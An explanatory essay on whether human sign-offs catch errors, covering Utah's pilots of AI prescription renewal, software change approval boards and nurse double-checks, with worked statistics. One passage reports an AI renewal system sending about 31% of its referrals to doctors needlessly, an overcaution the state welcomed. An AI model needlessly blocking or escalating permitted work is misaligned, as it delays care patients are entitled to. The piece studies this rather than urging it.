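A prescription renewal repeats a doctor's earlier decision, which is probably still right if nothing has changed. Asking a doctor to approve the renewal is meant to catch changes, such as weaker kidney function, a drug added by another clinic, or a condition that has gone away. The doctor can catch these only by looking at the relevant information, most of which isn't in the renewal request.

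### What a renewal decision depends on

| Question | Where the answer usually is |
|---|---|
| Is this still the right drug and dose? | The latest prescription, in the pharmacy record |
| Does it interact with anything else the patient takes? | The pharmacy record, plus the patient for drugs bought without a prescription |
| Is it working, and does it cause side effects? | The patient, and measurements such as blood pressure |
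| Is the dose still safe for the kidneys and liver? | Recent blood tests |
| Does the patient still need it? | Clinic notes and hospital letters |

A pharmacy record mainly lists the drugs a patient has collected, so it doesn't reliably contain other medical information that matters for a renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave examples of such information in its May 2026 memorandum. The dose of metformin, a common diabetes drug, depends on how well the kidneys work. Statins, which lower cholesterol, can affect the liver. Blood pressure readings may show that a drug now lowers the pressure too far.

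The pharmacist who fills the prescription can also consult the pharmacy record, so the doctor adds most by checking what the pharmacist can't see. Suppose 100 renewals each contain one error. The pharmacy record shows 60 of the errors, and only the clinic's record shows the other 40. The pharmacist later catches 80% of the 60 and none of the 40. If a doctor reads only the pharmacy record and catches 42 errors, the pharmacist would have caught about 34 of them anyway, assuming the two people's misses are independent, so the doctor's marginal catch is about eight. A doctor who reads only the blood tests and clinic notes and catches 20 errors has a marginal catch of 20, because the pharmacist would have missed them all.

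### How doctors renew in practice

Busy doctors are likely to renew prescriptions without reading the clinic record. According to the Utah office, renewal requests in US primary care often go into a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with little review of each patient's recent tests, blood pressure or changes in health. In some practices, staff prepare the renewals and a doctor signs a batch in one sitting. Prescribing software can warn about drug interactions, but doctors override many of its alerts.

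These descriptions suggest a low catch rate for errors visible only in the clinic record, but they don't measure it. The Utah office noted that there is limited precise national data on how thoroughly clinicians review each renewal.

Most US states let pharmacists renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Utah pharmacists may do this for a drug the patient is currently taking, other than a controlled substance, up to 30 days' supply or the quantity last dispensed. Such laws remove the checkpoint for a short period, so researchers could compare harm after these emergency refills with harm after doctor-approved renewals. Patients who run out of medicine probably differ from those who ask in time, however, which could bias the comparison.

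Refusing or delaying a sound renewal can also do harm. The Utah office cited an estimate that about 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, though only some of those deaths are related to renewals. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, a figure that includes patients who can't afford the drug.

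### How the Doctronic pilot works

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic, a telehealth company, renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The state and the company signed the terms in October 2025, in a document still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company during the trial.

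A patient proves their identity online and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software then looks in Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks about eight matters:

- the exact drug, dose and frequency
- the condition it treats
- whether it is working
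- side effects
- other drugs and supplements
- recent illness and any blood tests that are due
- allergies
- symptoms of the underlying condition

The AI then either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan. A patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI.

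These questions cover more than a hurried clinician is likely to ask, but the AI has to rely on the patient and the pharmacy database for the answers. If a patient's kidneys have weakened and the patient doesn't know it, the AI asks the right question, gets a wrong answer and recommends renewal. The recommendation fits the file, so a doctor who reads the AI's notes has no reason to object, and the patient gets the wrong dose.

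The Utah office considered requiring Doctronic either to obtain each patient's clinic record or to arrange a free video visit. It instead recommended that Doctronic only have to suggest both options and record why a patient declines them. The office cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the stricter rule could shut many of them out. It also argued that the stricter rule would hold the AI to a higher standard than some existing ways of getting a renewal, such as telehealth services and emergency refills. But it conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which this pilot covers.

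The doctor who first prescribed the drug may not notice the problem either. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic doesn't alert that doctor to the renewal, although it does send the data to Surescripts, where other clinics' systems can find it.

### What the first five months measured

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The doctors considered 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious.

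For every 1,000 requests, this works out as follows:

| What the AI did | What the doctors concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor wanted more information; the second approved | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor approved with the information available | 22 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | The doctor agreed that it needed one | 193 |
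| Passed the case to a doctor | The doctor found this overly cautious | 87 |

These are rates of agreement, and they are better evidence about the AI than about the doctors. If a case needed a doctor whenever neither reviewer would approve it, the AI referred 193 of the 215 cases that needed one (90%), along with 87 of the 785 that didn't (11%). If the first doctor's opinion is the standard instead, the AI referred only 75% of the cases that needed a doctor. Both calculations assume the doctors' judgement is correct, so neither can reveal the doctors' own mistakes. To find those, someone would have to re-review the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved.

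The 97% figure is especially flattering because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals the first had questioned, so the second review could turn an objection into an approval but never an approval into an objection. Suppose second doctors had reviewed every recommended renewal and also questioned 9%. Both doctors questioned 3%, so at least one would have questioned 15% (9 + 9 − 3), and both would have approved only 85%. The same judgements could therefore give 97% if a renewal needs one approval, or 85% if it needs two.

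State of Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, undated slides for the medical licensing board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. In the example above, the two doctors would agree on 88% of cases, close to the 91% agreement with the AI. But two doctors who each questioned 9% of renewals at random would still agree on 84%, because both would approve most of them.

It is also unclear how many of the doctors' questions uncovered an error. A doctor who asks for a kidney test has caught an error only if the result shows that the renewal was wrong. If the result is normal, the request has delayed a sound renewal. Counting the errors caught would require following each case until the result came back.

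Disagreement between an AI and a doctor doesn't by itself show who is right. Doctronic told the state that in an earlier company study of 500 urgent-care cases, its AI and clinicians reached the same main diagnosis 81% of the time. Where they differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance superior in 36% of cases. Because the study covered urgent care, it is weak evidence about renewals.

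The reviewers in the Utah pilot were Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. Doctronic would like the AI to approve more requests, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" in response to the overly cautious cases. But the Utah office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. A more permissive setting would probably approve more faulty renewals as well as more sound ones, and the figures from the first five months would no longer apply.

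About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases where its doctors disagreed with the AI, and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". These findings are mildly reassuring, but the ratings leave out any case where the doctor and the AI made the same mistake.

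The state has since started an independent review. The review would be most informative if the reviewing doctors examined a random sample of approved renewals, with the clinic records and without knowing what the first doctor decided. The state could also have Doctronic add fictitious patients to its doctors' queue, such as one whose recent blood test rules out the current dose, and block those prescriptions from reaching a pharmacy.

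### What the critics and the state both assume

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, adjust the dose where necessary and look for side effects and interactions. Without this review, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen made a similar case in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), rejecting the idea that renewal is low-risk administrative work.

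The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They mainly argued that the pilot was already safe and met the usual standard of care because a licensed physician was checking each of the AI's decisions. They invited the board to examine the pilot's concordance and escalation rates.

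The state and the board both relied on assumptions about how many errors reviewing doctors catch, but neither had measured it. The state treated the presence of a reviewing doctor as proof of safety. The board described the careful reassessment that a renewal ought to involve, but in a memorandum two weeks later, the Utah office described clinicians working through a queue. If doctors usually review renewals that superficially, replacing their review with the AI's questions may do patients little harm or even help them. The doctors in the pilot's first phase would then also offer less protection than the state claimed, unless they review more carefully than doctors usually do.

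The ACP, which represents internal medicine physicians, wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. It argued that agreement with reviewers doesn't establish safety, and that argument applies to the data the state had offered the board. It also applies to the physician oversight the ACP wants to keep, because a doctor's approval doesn't establish safety either.

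Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned about "scope creep" in a commentary on the pilot quoted by TechTarget. By this she meant a company making large changes to a system after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Retuning the AI to approve more requests could be one such change.

### How much 250 patients can show

The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI's renewals go straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews every one afterward. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

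Press accounts differ on these numbers. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, or roughly 2,250 in total across the nine or so classes on Doctronic's drug list. HLTH (2026) and Fierce Healthcare both describe the second phase as a 10% sample, which would cover only 100 of 1,000 patients. The state's April letter fits the agreement better, since it describes review soon after issue in the second phase and random sampling only in the third. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* also gives the agreement's figures. The agreement does allow written amendments, so its figures could have changed.

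In early July 2026, the pilot was still in its first phase and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story. The agreement's initial 12 months ended in October, and its terms allowed one extension of up to a year.

If none of the 250 patients in a phase suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 12 in 1,000, by the rule of three. Zero cases among the next 1,000 patients would lower that limit to about 3 in 1,000. If the AI's renewals seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no cases among 250 patients and a 37% chance of seeing none among 1,000.

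Even those limits hold only if every serious event is reported. If people report only half of these events, the limits double. A renewed drug may also take 90 days to cause harm, and the phase may be over by then.

A lack of harm in the first phase also doesn't show that the second would be safe, because doctors review every renewal before it goes out in the first phase and the second removes that check. The doctors may have stopped dangerous renewals that the AI recommended. The useful figure for deciding whether to move to the second phase is the number of dangerous renewals the AI recommended, including any that the doctors missed.

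In the second phase, patients receive renewals before a doctor has seen them, so the pilot can begin to show how the AI performs without advance review. Pharmacists see these renewals before the doctors do, and the company must start tracking how often pharmacists ask for a doctor's review. If the doctors then reviewed the renewals without knowing which ones the pharmacists had questioned, the state could compare the problems each group found and estimate how many errors both missed. It would also learn which of the errors caught by doctors the pharmacists would have caught anyway. The agreement doesn't call for this comparison, and it lists no target for pharmacists' requests in the first phase, when those requests could have exposed errors that the doctors had approved.

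Sampling in the third phase gives individual patients little protection. If the company handles 2,000 renewals a month and four are dangerous, a 5% sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one of the four, and a 10% sample about a 34% chance. The patient may also have collected the medication before the doctor reviews the renewal.

### Checking the drug list

With about 190 drugs and 250 patients, the first phase averages between one and two patients per drug, so doctors may not see any renewals for some of the riskier drugs. Deciding in advance which drugs the AI may renew avoids this problem.

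The original list excluded controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Doctors and pharmacists licensed in Utah reviewed it before launch, and the state removed several more drugs on their advice. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, stayed on the list. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards later raised concerns about drugs of this kind, and in May the Utah office proposed removing flecainide and similar drugs. The state's slides for the board show that one drug has been removed.

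For other drugs, the office proposed rules about when the AI may renew:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Questions about bleeding, new drugs and planned procedures before each refill, with any "yes" going to a doctor; current laboratory values on file; a doctor's visit at about day 90 and reviews twice a year after that |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a doctor's visit at day 60 and every quarter after that |
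| Chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill; a doctor's visit at day 90 |

Rules like these avoid some of the weaknesses of case-by-case review. Software can block a chlorthalidone renewal when no blood test is on file, and it does so equally reliably however many requests it handles. A clinician working through a queue is likely to overlook the missing test, and a pharmacist may have no way to see that it is missing. A change to the rule also applies to every later patient, not only the one whose renewal is under review.

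But rules ignore differences between patients. Removing flecainide from the list blocks all flecainide renewals, including the safe ones as well as the dangerous ones. A rule that requires a blood test doesn't guarantee that anyone interprets the result properly, and the questions about bleeding work only if patients answer them accurately. The people who write the list can also miss things. For example, metformin is still on it, although the office's memorandum names it as a drug for which kidney tests matter. Reviewing individual cases could expose such gaps if the reviewers report what they find to whoever maintains the list.

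### New prescriptions for acne

By October 2026, Utah had pilots with four companies: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Legion's pilot also covers renewals, and it too begins with physicians reviewing 250 requests. Nolla's AI issues first prescriptions for acne rather than renewals. The patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. There is no earlier doctor's decision to rely on, so the reviewer must also consider whether the diagnosis is right.

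ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's three stages of doctor review. Two doctors independently review and approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews each one afterward, at least weekly. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or a request for human help. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

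Having two doctors review each case independently improves on Doctronic's arrangement, if the state looks at their separate decisions. If each doctor finds five faulty prescriptions, including three that both find, they have found seven between them. The capture–recapture formula gives an estimated total of about eight, so they have probably missed at least one. This estimate is very rough because there are so few errors, but no estimate can be made from Doctronic's published figures.

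The 95% target is harder to defend. Doctronic's results would either miss it at 91% or meet it at 97%, depending on whether the second doctor's opinion counts. An agreement target also rewards weak review. Suppose 10% of the AI's prescriptions are faulty and the doctors never reject a sound one. If the doctors catch every error, they agree with the AI 90% of the time, so the company misses the target and must wait. If they catch only 40% of the errors, agreement rises to 96% and the company meets the target.

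With this few patients, requiring no serious adverse events adds little. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% if none of 100 patients has such an event, or about 0.6% if none of 500 does. As the company points out, acne is a fairly safe place to start, so serious harm may well be much rarer than that. The state has at least provided for outside scrutiny from the start. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to give individual patients' data, with identifying details removed, to auditors vetted by the office. Those auditors could re-review prescriptions that the company's doctors approved and begin to measure what the doctors miss.

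## Do change approvals prevent failed software changes?

Software teams usually learn quickly that a change has failed, because customers lose service or staff have to repair something, whereas a doctor who approves a faulty prescription renewal may never hear about it. Large organisations log these software incidents and often trace them to the change responsible, so failure rates exist for hundreds of thousands of approved changes. But the figures usually lack a comparison group of similar changes that didn't need approval.

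### From the author to the live system

An engineer edits a copy of the code and runs automated tests on it. In peer review, a colleague reads the edited lines, asks for corrections and approves the result. The engineer then merges it into the version the whole team shares. Some organisations release the change at that point, but others, especially banks, add another human checkpoint run by people outside the team.

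*Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) describes change approval at ING, a Dutch bank with over 15,000 engineers. A team files a ticket explaining the change, and software scores the change's risk from 0 to 100, based on factors such as how many services it affects and how easily the team could recover from a failure. An approval group then judges whether the change is ready, and the product owner, who is responsible for the product, must accept the change's quality and risks. If they approve, the team releases the change in an agreed time slot and later records whether it worked.

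Regulation accounts for some of this. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which shares the abbreviation DORA with the research programme but is unrelated to it, requires financial firms to record, test, assess and approve their changes. Many rules also require approval by somebody other than the author, partly as a guard against fraud, but a colleague's code review can satisfy that. The paperwork can be heavy. An engineer at Morgan Stanley counted 81 steps to get the paperwork for a single line of code created and approved, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. (One of that article's authors runs a company that sells change-control software.)

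### What the DORA surveys found

The best-known case against change advisory boards comes from surveys of people who work in software. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, based on a survey of more than 9,200 of them, found that teams delivered software more slowly where an outside body had to approve changes. Those teams recovered from failures no faster, and the approval had "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes".

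DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people. DORA recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It measured approval by asking respondents to rate statements on a scale. Some statements described a formal process run by an outside board or senior manager, and others described a light, clearly understood one. It measured failures by asking what percentage of changes led to degraded service and then needed a fix. It also asked how often the organisation released software, how long a change took to go live and how long a repair took, and used all four answers to sort respondents into four performance groups.

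Respondents with a formal outside approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. That group was about 12% of the sample, so if half of all respondents had such a process, roughly 17% of those with one would be low performers, compared with 7% of those without. The ratio is weak evidence about failures, because slow delivery also puts a respondent in the lowest group. DORA looked at failure rates separately and found no evidence that formal approval was associated with lower ones. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by the researchers behind DORA, goes further and calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies.

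### How a delay could make changes riskier

DORA's explanation is that teams that must wait for approval release less often and put more into each release. Suppose a team makes 20 small changes a month, each with a 2% chance of containing a serious fault. If it releases them one at a time, 2% of its releases fail. If it must wait for a monthly meeting and release all 20 together, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

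Batching adds no faults in this example, but it makes existing ones harder to deal with. Engineers have 20 possible causes to investigate instead of one, and withdrawing the release also removes its good changes. Batching could also add faults, because changes that work separately may clash when they go live together.

The example also shows that failure rates can mislead when batch sizes differ. If the monthly board catches half of the faulty changes, each remaining change has about a 1% chance of being faulty, and about 18% of the monthly releases fail. A team that has no board and releases each change separately would see only about 2% of its releases fail, but twice as many faults would reach its customers. If survey respondents count a whole release as one change, a useful board could therefore appear to make failures more common.

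DORA tested the batch explanation in its 2019 data and found support for it. This is in some tension with *Accelerate*, which found no correlation between outside approval and the failure rate. If larger batches cause more failures but the overall rate doesn't rise, something must be offsetting those failures, possibly the errors that the boards catch. In that case, an organisation might do best to keep the check but make it much faster.

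### Why the surveys don't settle it

The surveys are fairly convincing evidence about delays, since people know when they are waiting for a board, but they are much weaker evidence about whether approvals prevent failed changes.

The failure rates are respondents' estimates, and the 2019 report gives them only in broad bands. The typical respondent in each of the top three groups was in the 0–15% band, and the typical low performer was in the 46–60% band. Kapel and colleagues counted tickets at ING and found that 2.4% of changes caused a high-priority incident. That is a narrower definition of failure than DORA's, but it suggests that large relative differences can go unseen within the lowest band. For example, an approval step that cut failures from 3% to 1.5% would leave an organisation in the same band. A software specialist at Deutsche Bank, which ran the DORA survey internally, also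 warned in the Team Topologies article that experienced teams may judge themselves more harshly than novices do.

The 2014 survey has a similar weakness. Puppet Labs found that the failure rate did not correlate with any specific practice. If the failure rate has no strong link even with automated testing, the lack of one with approval is poor evidence that approval does nothing.

A further problem is that organisations choose their own approval process, and those with fragile systems have more reason to choose a strict one. DORA acknowledges that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Here is how that could hide a real benefit:

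| Kind of organisation | Share with outside approval | Failure rate without approval | Failure rate with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile systems | 70% | 10% | 6% |
| Robust systems | 30% | 3% | 2% |

In this invented example, approval prevents at least a third of failures in both kinds of organisation. But if the two kinds are equally common and make the same number of changes, the average failure rate is 4.8% with approval and 5.1% without it, so a survey would show almost no difference.

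DORA checked whether industry, company size and respondents' experience affected performance. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees did worse, which DORA attributed partly to heavy approval processes and partly to tightly coupled systems, in which a change to one part easily breaks another. The two tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell from a survey which one lowers performance. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* links less manual approval to more effective change management, but the firms with less manual approval also had more automated testing.

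### A million changes at financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, had data on the changes themselves. For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), it analysed over a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019, along with questionnaires and workshops. Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives these failure rates:

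| Type of change | Share that caused an incident | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 1.6% | 13,767 |
| Major changes | 3.8% | about 2,600 |
| Emergency changes | 1.5% | not given |

The counts imply about 860,000 changes, so the rates may not cover the full million. About 68,000 (8%) were major, and these caused 19% of the incidents. A board that reviews only major changes can't prevent the other 81%.

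Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA said this raised questions about how well boards work as a form of assurance. But the approval rate alone doesn't show how many faulty changes a board caught. If a board approves 900 of 1,000 major changes and 34 of the approved changes cause incidents, it may have caught anywhere from none of the faulty changes to about 75% of them, depending on how many of the 100 it rejected were faulty.

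The boards that rejected no changes are harder to defend, though their record can be interpreted in at least three ways. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) describes a tendency towards "rubber-stamping" and questions whether board members are competent to judge the changes. The law firm also notes that most firms told the FCA they were confident in their ability to assess risks, and suspects they were overconfident.

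Alternatively, the meeting may help before it is held, if teams that expect hard questions add tests, write better plans for undoing the change, or withdraw weak proposals. The FCA's approval figures cannot show whether this happens.

Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports another possibility, raised by the FCA. Boards may work more like flight control, deciding when each change can go out rather than whether it is sound. If so, a board may prevent an outage by moving a database upgrade away from payday, even though it records the change as approved.

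A firm can check whether its own change approval board prevents failures. It can count the changes that teams amended or withdrew shortly before a meeting, and those that the board rescheduled. It can also submit a few proposals with planted faults, such as a rollback plan that would not work, and block their release even if the board approves them. A board that misses the faults, moves no dates and prompts no amendments probably isn't preventing many failures.

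HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that emergency changes failed slightly less often than changes in general, even though they can go out without the usual rigorous assurance. This may not be further evidence against approval, because an emergency change is often a small repair that several experts are watching closely. The FCA suggested that people may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that an incident may already be open when the change goes in. In the second case, staff might record a failed repair as part of the existing incident rather than as a new one.

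In favour of formal process, the FCA found that firms with governance arrangements more than a year old had a lower proportion of changes that caused incidents than firms with newer arrangements. But governance covers much more than a board's vote, including who is responsible for a change and how the firm manages its risks. A firm with settled arrangements may also be more stable in other ways. According to Regulation Tomorrow, firms with higher success rates also tended to have less legacy technology and to make smaller, more frequent releases, either of which could explain fewer failures.

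Staff at those firms have also had time to learn the process, and that may matter more than how strict it is. In DORA's 2019 survey, respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest performance group.

### What peer review finds

DORA recommends replacing outside approval with peer review and automated tests. Peer review was one of the top five predictors of performance in the 2014 survey. But the researchers had dropped the rate of failed changes from their definition of performance because it didn't correlate with the other measures. So the result shows that teams with peer review delivered and recovered faster, but it doesn't show whether fewer of their changes failed.

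Finding defects was the main reason managers and programmers at Microsoft gave for reviewing code, in a survey of 165 managers and 873 programmers cited in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025). But Beller and colleagues found that 75% of the issues raised in review concerned maintainability, such as confusing structure, poor documentation and untidy layout, according to *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025). The other 25% concerned function, such as a missing or wrong feature or a failure to detect invalid input. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that only about 1% of review comments address security.

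Maintainability problems rarely cause immediate outages. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017) ranks them lowest on a five-level severity scale, with crashes highest. Fixing them may prevent later mistakes by making the code easier to understand, but a count of review comments would greatly overstate how many failures the review prevented.

These percentages also don't give a catch rate, because they describe what reviewers mentioned, not what they missed. A reviewer who writes three comments about naming and one about a serious bug may have found the only bug there was. The same paper cites a more worrying finding by Thongtanunam and colleagues that in files that turned out to be defective, reviewers had tended to discuss maintainability rather than function. The untidy code may have distracted them from the bugs, or code that is hard to read may attract more comments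 about style and also contain more bugs.

Studies cited in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) report that 64.7% of pull requests (code changes submitted for review) had no comments, and that 18% got a "looks good to me". A sound change needs no comments, so these figures, like an approval rate, don't show whether reviewers checked carefully. They do show that a logged approval is poor evidence of a thorough check.

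Tests with known defects come closer to measuring the share of defects that reviewers catch. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with known security holes. None of the developers found all the holes, and more experienced developers did not reliably do better. Developers who reported more real holes also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparent differences in skill may have reflected how readily they reported problems. The developers also knew to look for security problems, which an ordinary reviewer might not be thinking about.

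McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues compared review records with the defects that users later reported for three open-source projects in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (2014). After allowing for differences such as the size and complexity of the code, they estimated that a component could have up to two additional defects after release if few of its changes had been reviewed, and up to five if reviewers had taken little part in the discussion. Careful teams may both review more and write better code, but the pattern fits the idea that reading a change matters more than signing off on it.

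A good review comment can also fail to prevent harm. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that the code's author may fix only part of the problem, or a later change may undo the fix. It also lists benefits of review that defect counts leave out, such as spreading knowledge of the code around the team.

### What each reviewer can see

Peer reviewers and boards look at different things, so they are likely to catch different errors:

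| | Peer review | Change advisory board |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the work | A colleague who often knows the code | Managers and specialists from other teams |
| Size of the item | Usually one change | Often a whole release, or many changes in one meeting |
| Evidence in view | The edited lines and the test results | A written description, a risk score and a release plan |
| Cost of a correction | Low, as the author is still working on it | Higher, as the team may miss its release slot |
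| Errors it is well placed to find | Faulty logic, missing tests | Clashes between teams, bad timing, no way to undo the change |

A board is poorly placed to find coding errors from a written description. DORA observes that people so far from a change might not understand its implications. But a peer reviewer may not know that another team plans to restart the same database that night.

The risk score may not help a board much either. When Kapel and colleagues tested ING's score, only 4% of the changes it marked as high risk caused a high-priority incident, so rejecting all of them would have stopped 24 sound changes for each faulty one. The score ranked a change that caused an incident above one that did not about 55% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The best machine-learning model they tried reached 71%, but 95% of its warnings were false alarms.

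The test may slightly understate the score's accuracy. Approvers had already seen the score and could cancel a change or ask for more testing, and the data cover only changes that went live. If a high score led people to fix a dangerous change, that change counts as a false alarm. The approvers may also have known things about a change that the score left out.

Given these differences, it makes sense for peers to review the code and for a board to handle coordination and unusually risky changes. Software can enforce simple limits, such as blocking any change that would raise storage costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it. The board would then have fewer changes to consider and more time for each.

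A large bank could test this arrangement instead of relying on surveys. It could still require a peer to approve every change, and randomly choose which of the lower-risk changes also go to the board. If skipping the board doubled the incident rate from 1.6% to 3.2%, about 1,400 changes in each group would probably be enough to show it. That is roughly a week's worth at ING, which made 175,000 changes in a year. Detecting a rise from 1.6% to 1.8% would take about 66,000 changes in each group, or nine months' worth.

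## Do second signatures and sign-off procedures catch errors?

Researchers have tested second signatures in randomised trials, but they have not tested change advisory boards this way. The results conflict, largely because a second signer may redo the calculation or only glance at a colleague's syringe.

### Two nurses and one drug

In the best-known trial, published in 1992, Kruse and colleagues randomised three Australian wards for older patients. One ward switched from double-checking to single-checking, one switched the other way, and one double-checked throughout. Over 46 weeks, the nurses gave 129,234 doses of oral, inhaled and topical drugs. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did, about 29% lower.

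Koyama and colleagues describe the trial's weaknesses in a systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019). Errors fell on all three wards during the trial, perhaps because staff knew that someone was counting them. The trial also counted some kinds of error only if someone chose to report them. When observers watch nurses give drugs, they find errors in 20–25% of doses, at least about 70 times the rate in the 1992 trial. Definitions and drugs differ between studies, but Kruse's team probably missed most of the errors.

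Even at face value, the benefit is small. Double-checking 100,000 doses would prevent 86 errors. Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that 1–4% of administration errors harm the patient, so perhaps one to three of the 86 would have caused harm, or somewhat more if the errors people report are the serious ones. At 5.5 minutes per check, a figure from a later study of children's wards, second nurses would spend about 107 hours to prevent each error.

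Koyama and colleagues found only 13 studies to include, and rated three of them good. Seven of the 13 compared errors with and without a double check, and none measured harm to patients. One of the two comparisons rated good observed 1,058 doses at a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower when two nurses had checked. But the study wasn't randomised, so the double-checked doses may have differed from the others in other ways.

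How researchers count errors can determine a study's result. In an American trial with 5,238 insulin injections, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched patients' records for errors in the single-check group. People report fewer errors than a search finds, so this method favoured double-checking. Even so, the difference in error rates was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for some nurses giving many of the injections.

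The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation, objected to the review's conclusion in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, noting that none of the seven comparisons favoured single checks. The objection is fair, because weak evidence can't show that a check is useless. But several of the comparisons were too small or too biased to show which method was better. At an Australian hospital that changed its policy, for example, staff reported four errors in one seven-month period and five in the other.

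### What the second nurse does before signing

A check is independent when the second nurse works out the answer without being shown the first nurse's, and primed when the second nurse sees or hears that answer first. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* gives an example of priming in which a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial, says that this is five units of insulin and asks a colleague to check it. The colleague now expects five units and is more likely to see that amount.

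Hospital policies usually ask for independent checks, but nurses rarely do them. At a Sydney children's hospital in 2016, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers noted how each check was done, and a reviewer who didn't know this compared the doses with the patients' charts to find errors. The policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. This is what the nurses did:

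| Check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or no double check | 231 | 6.5% |

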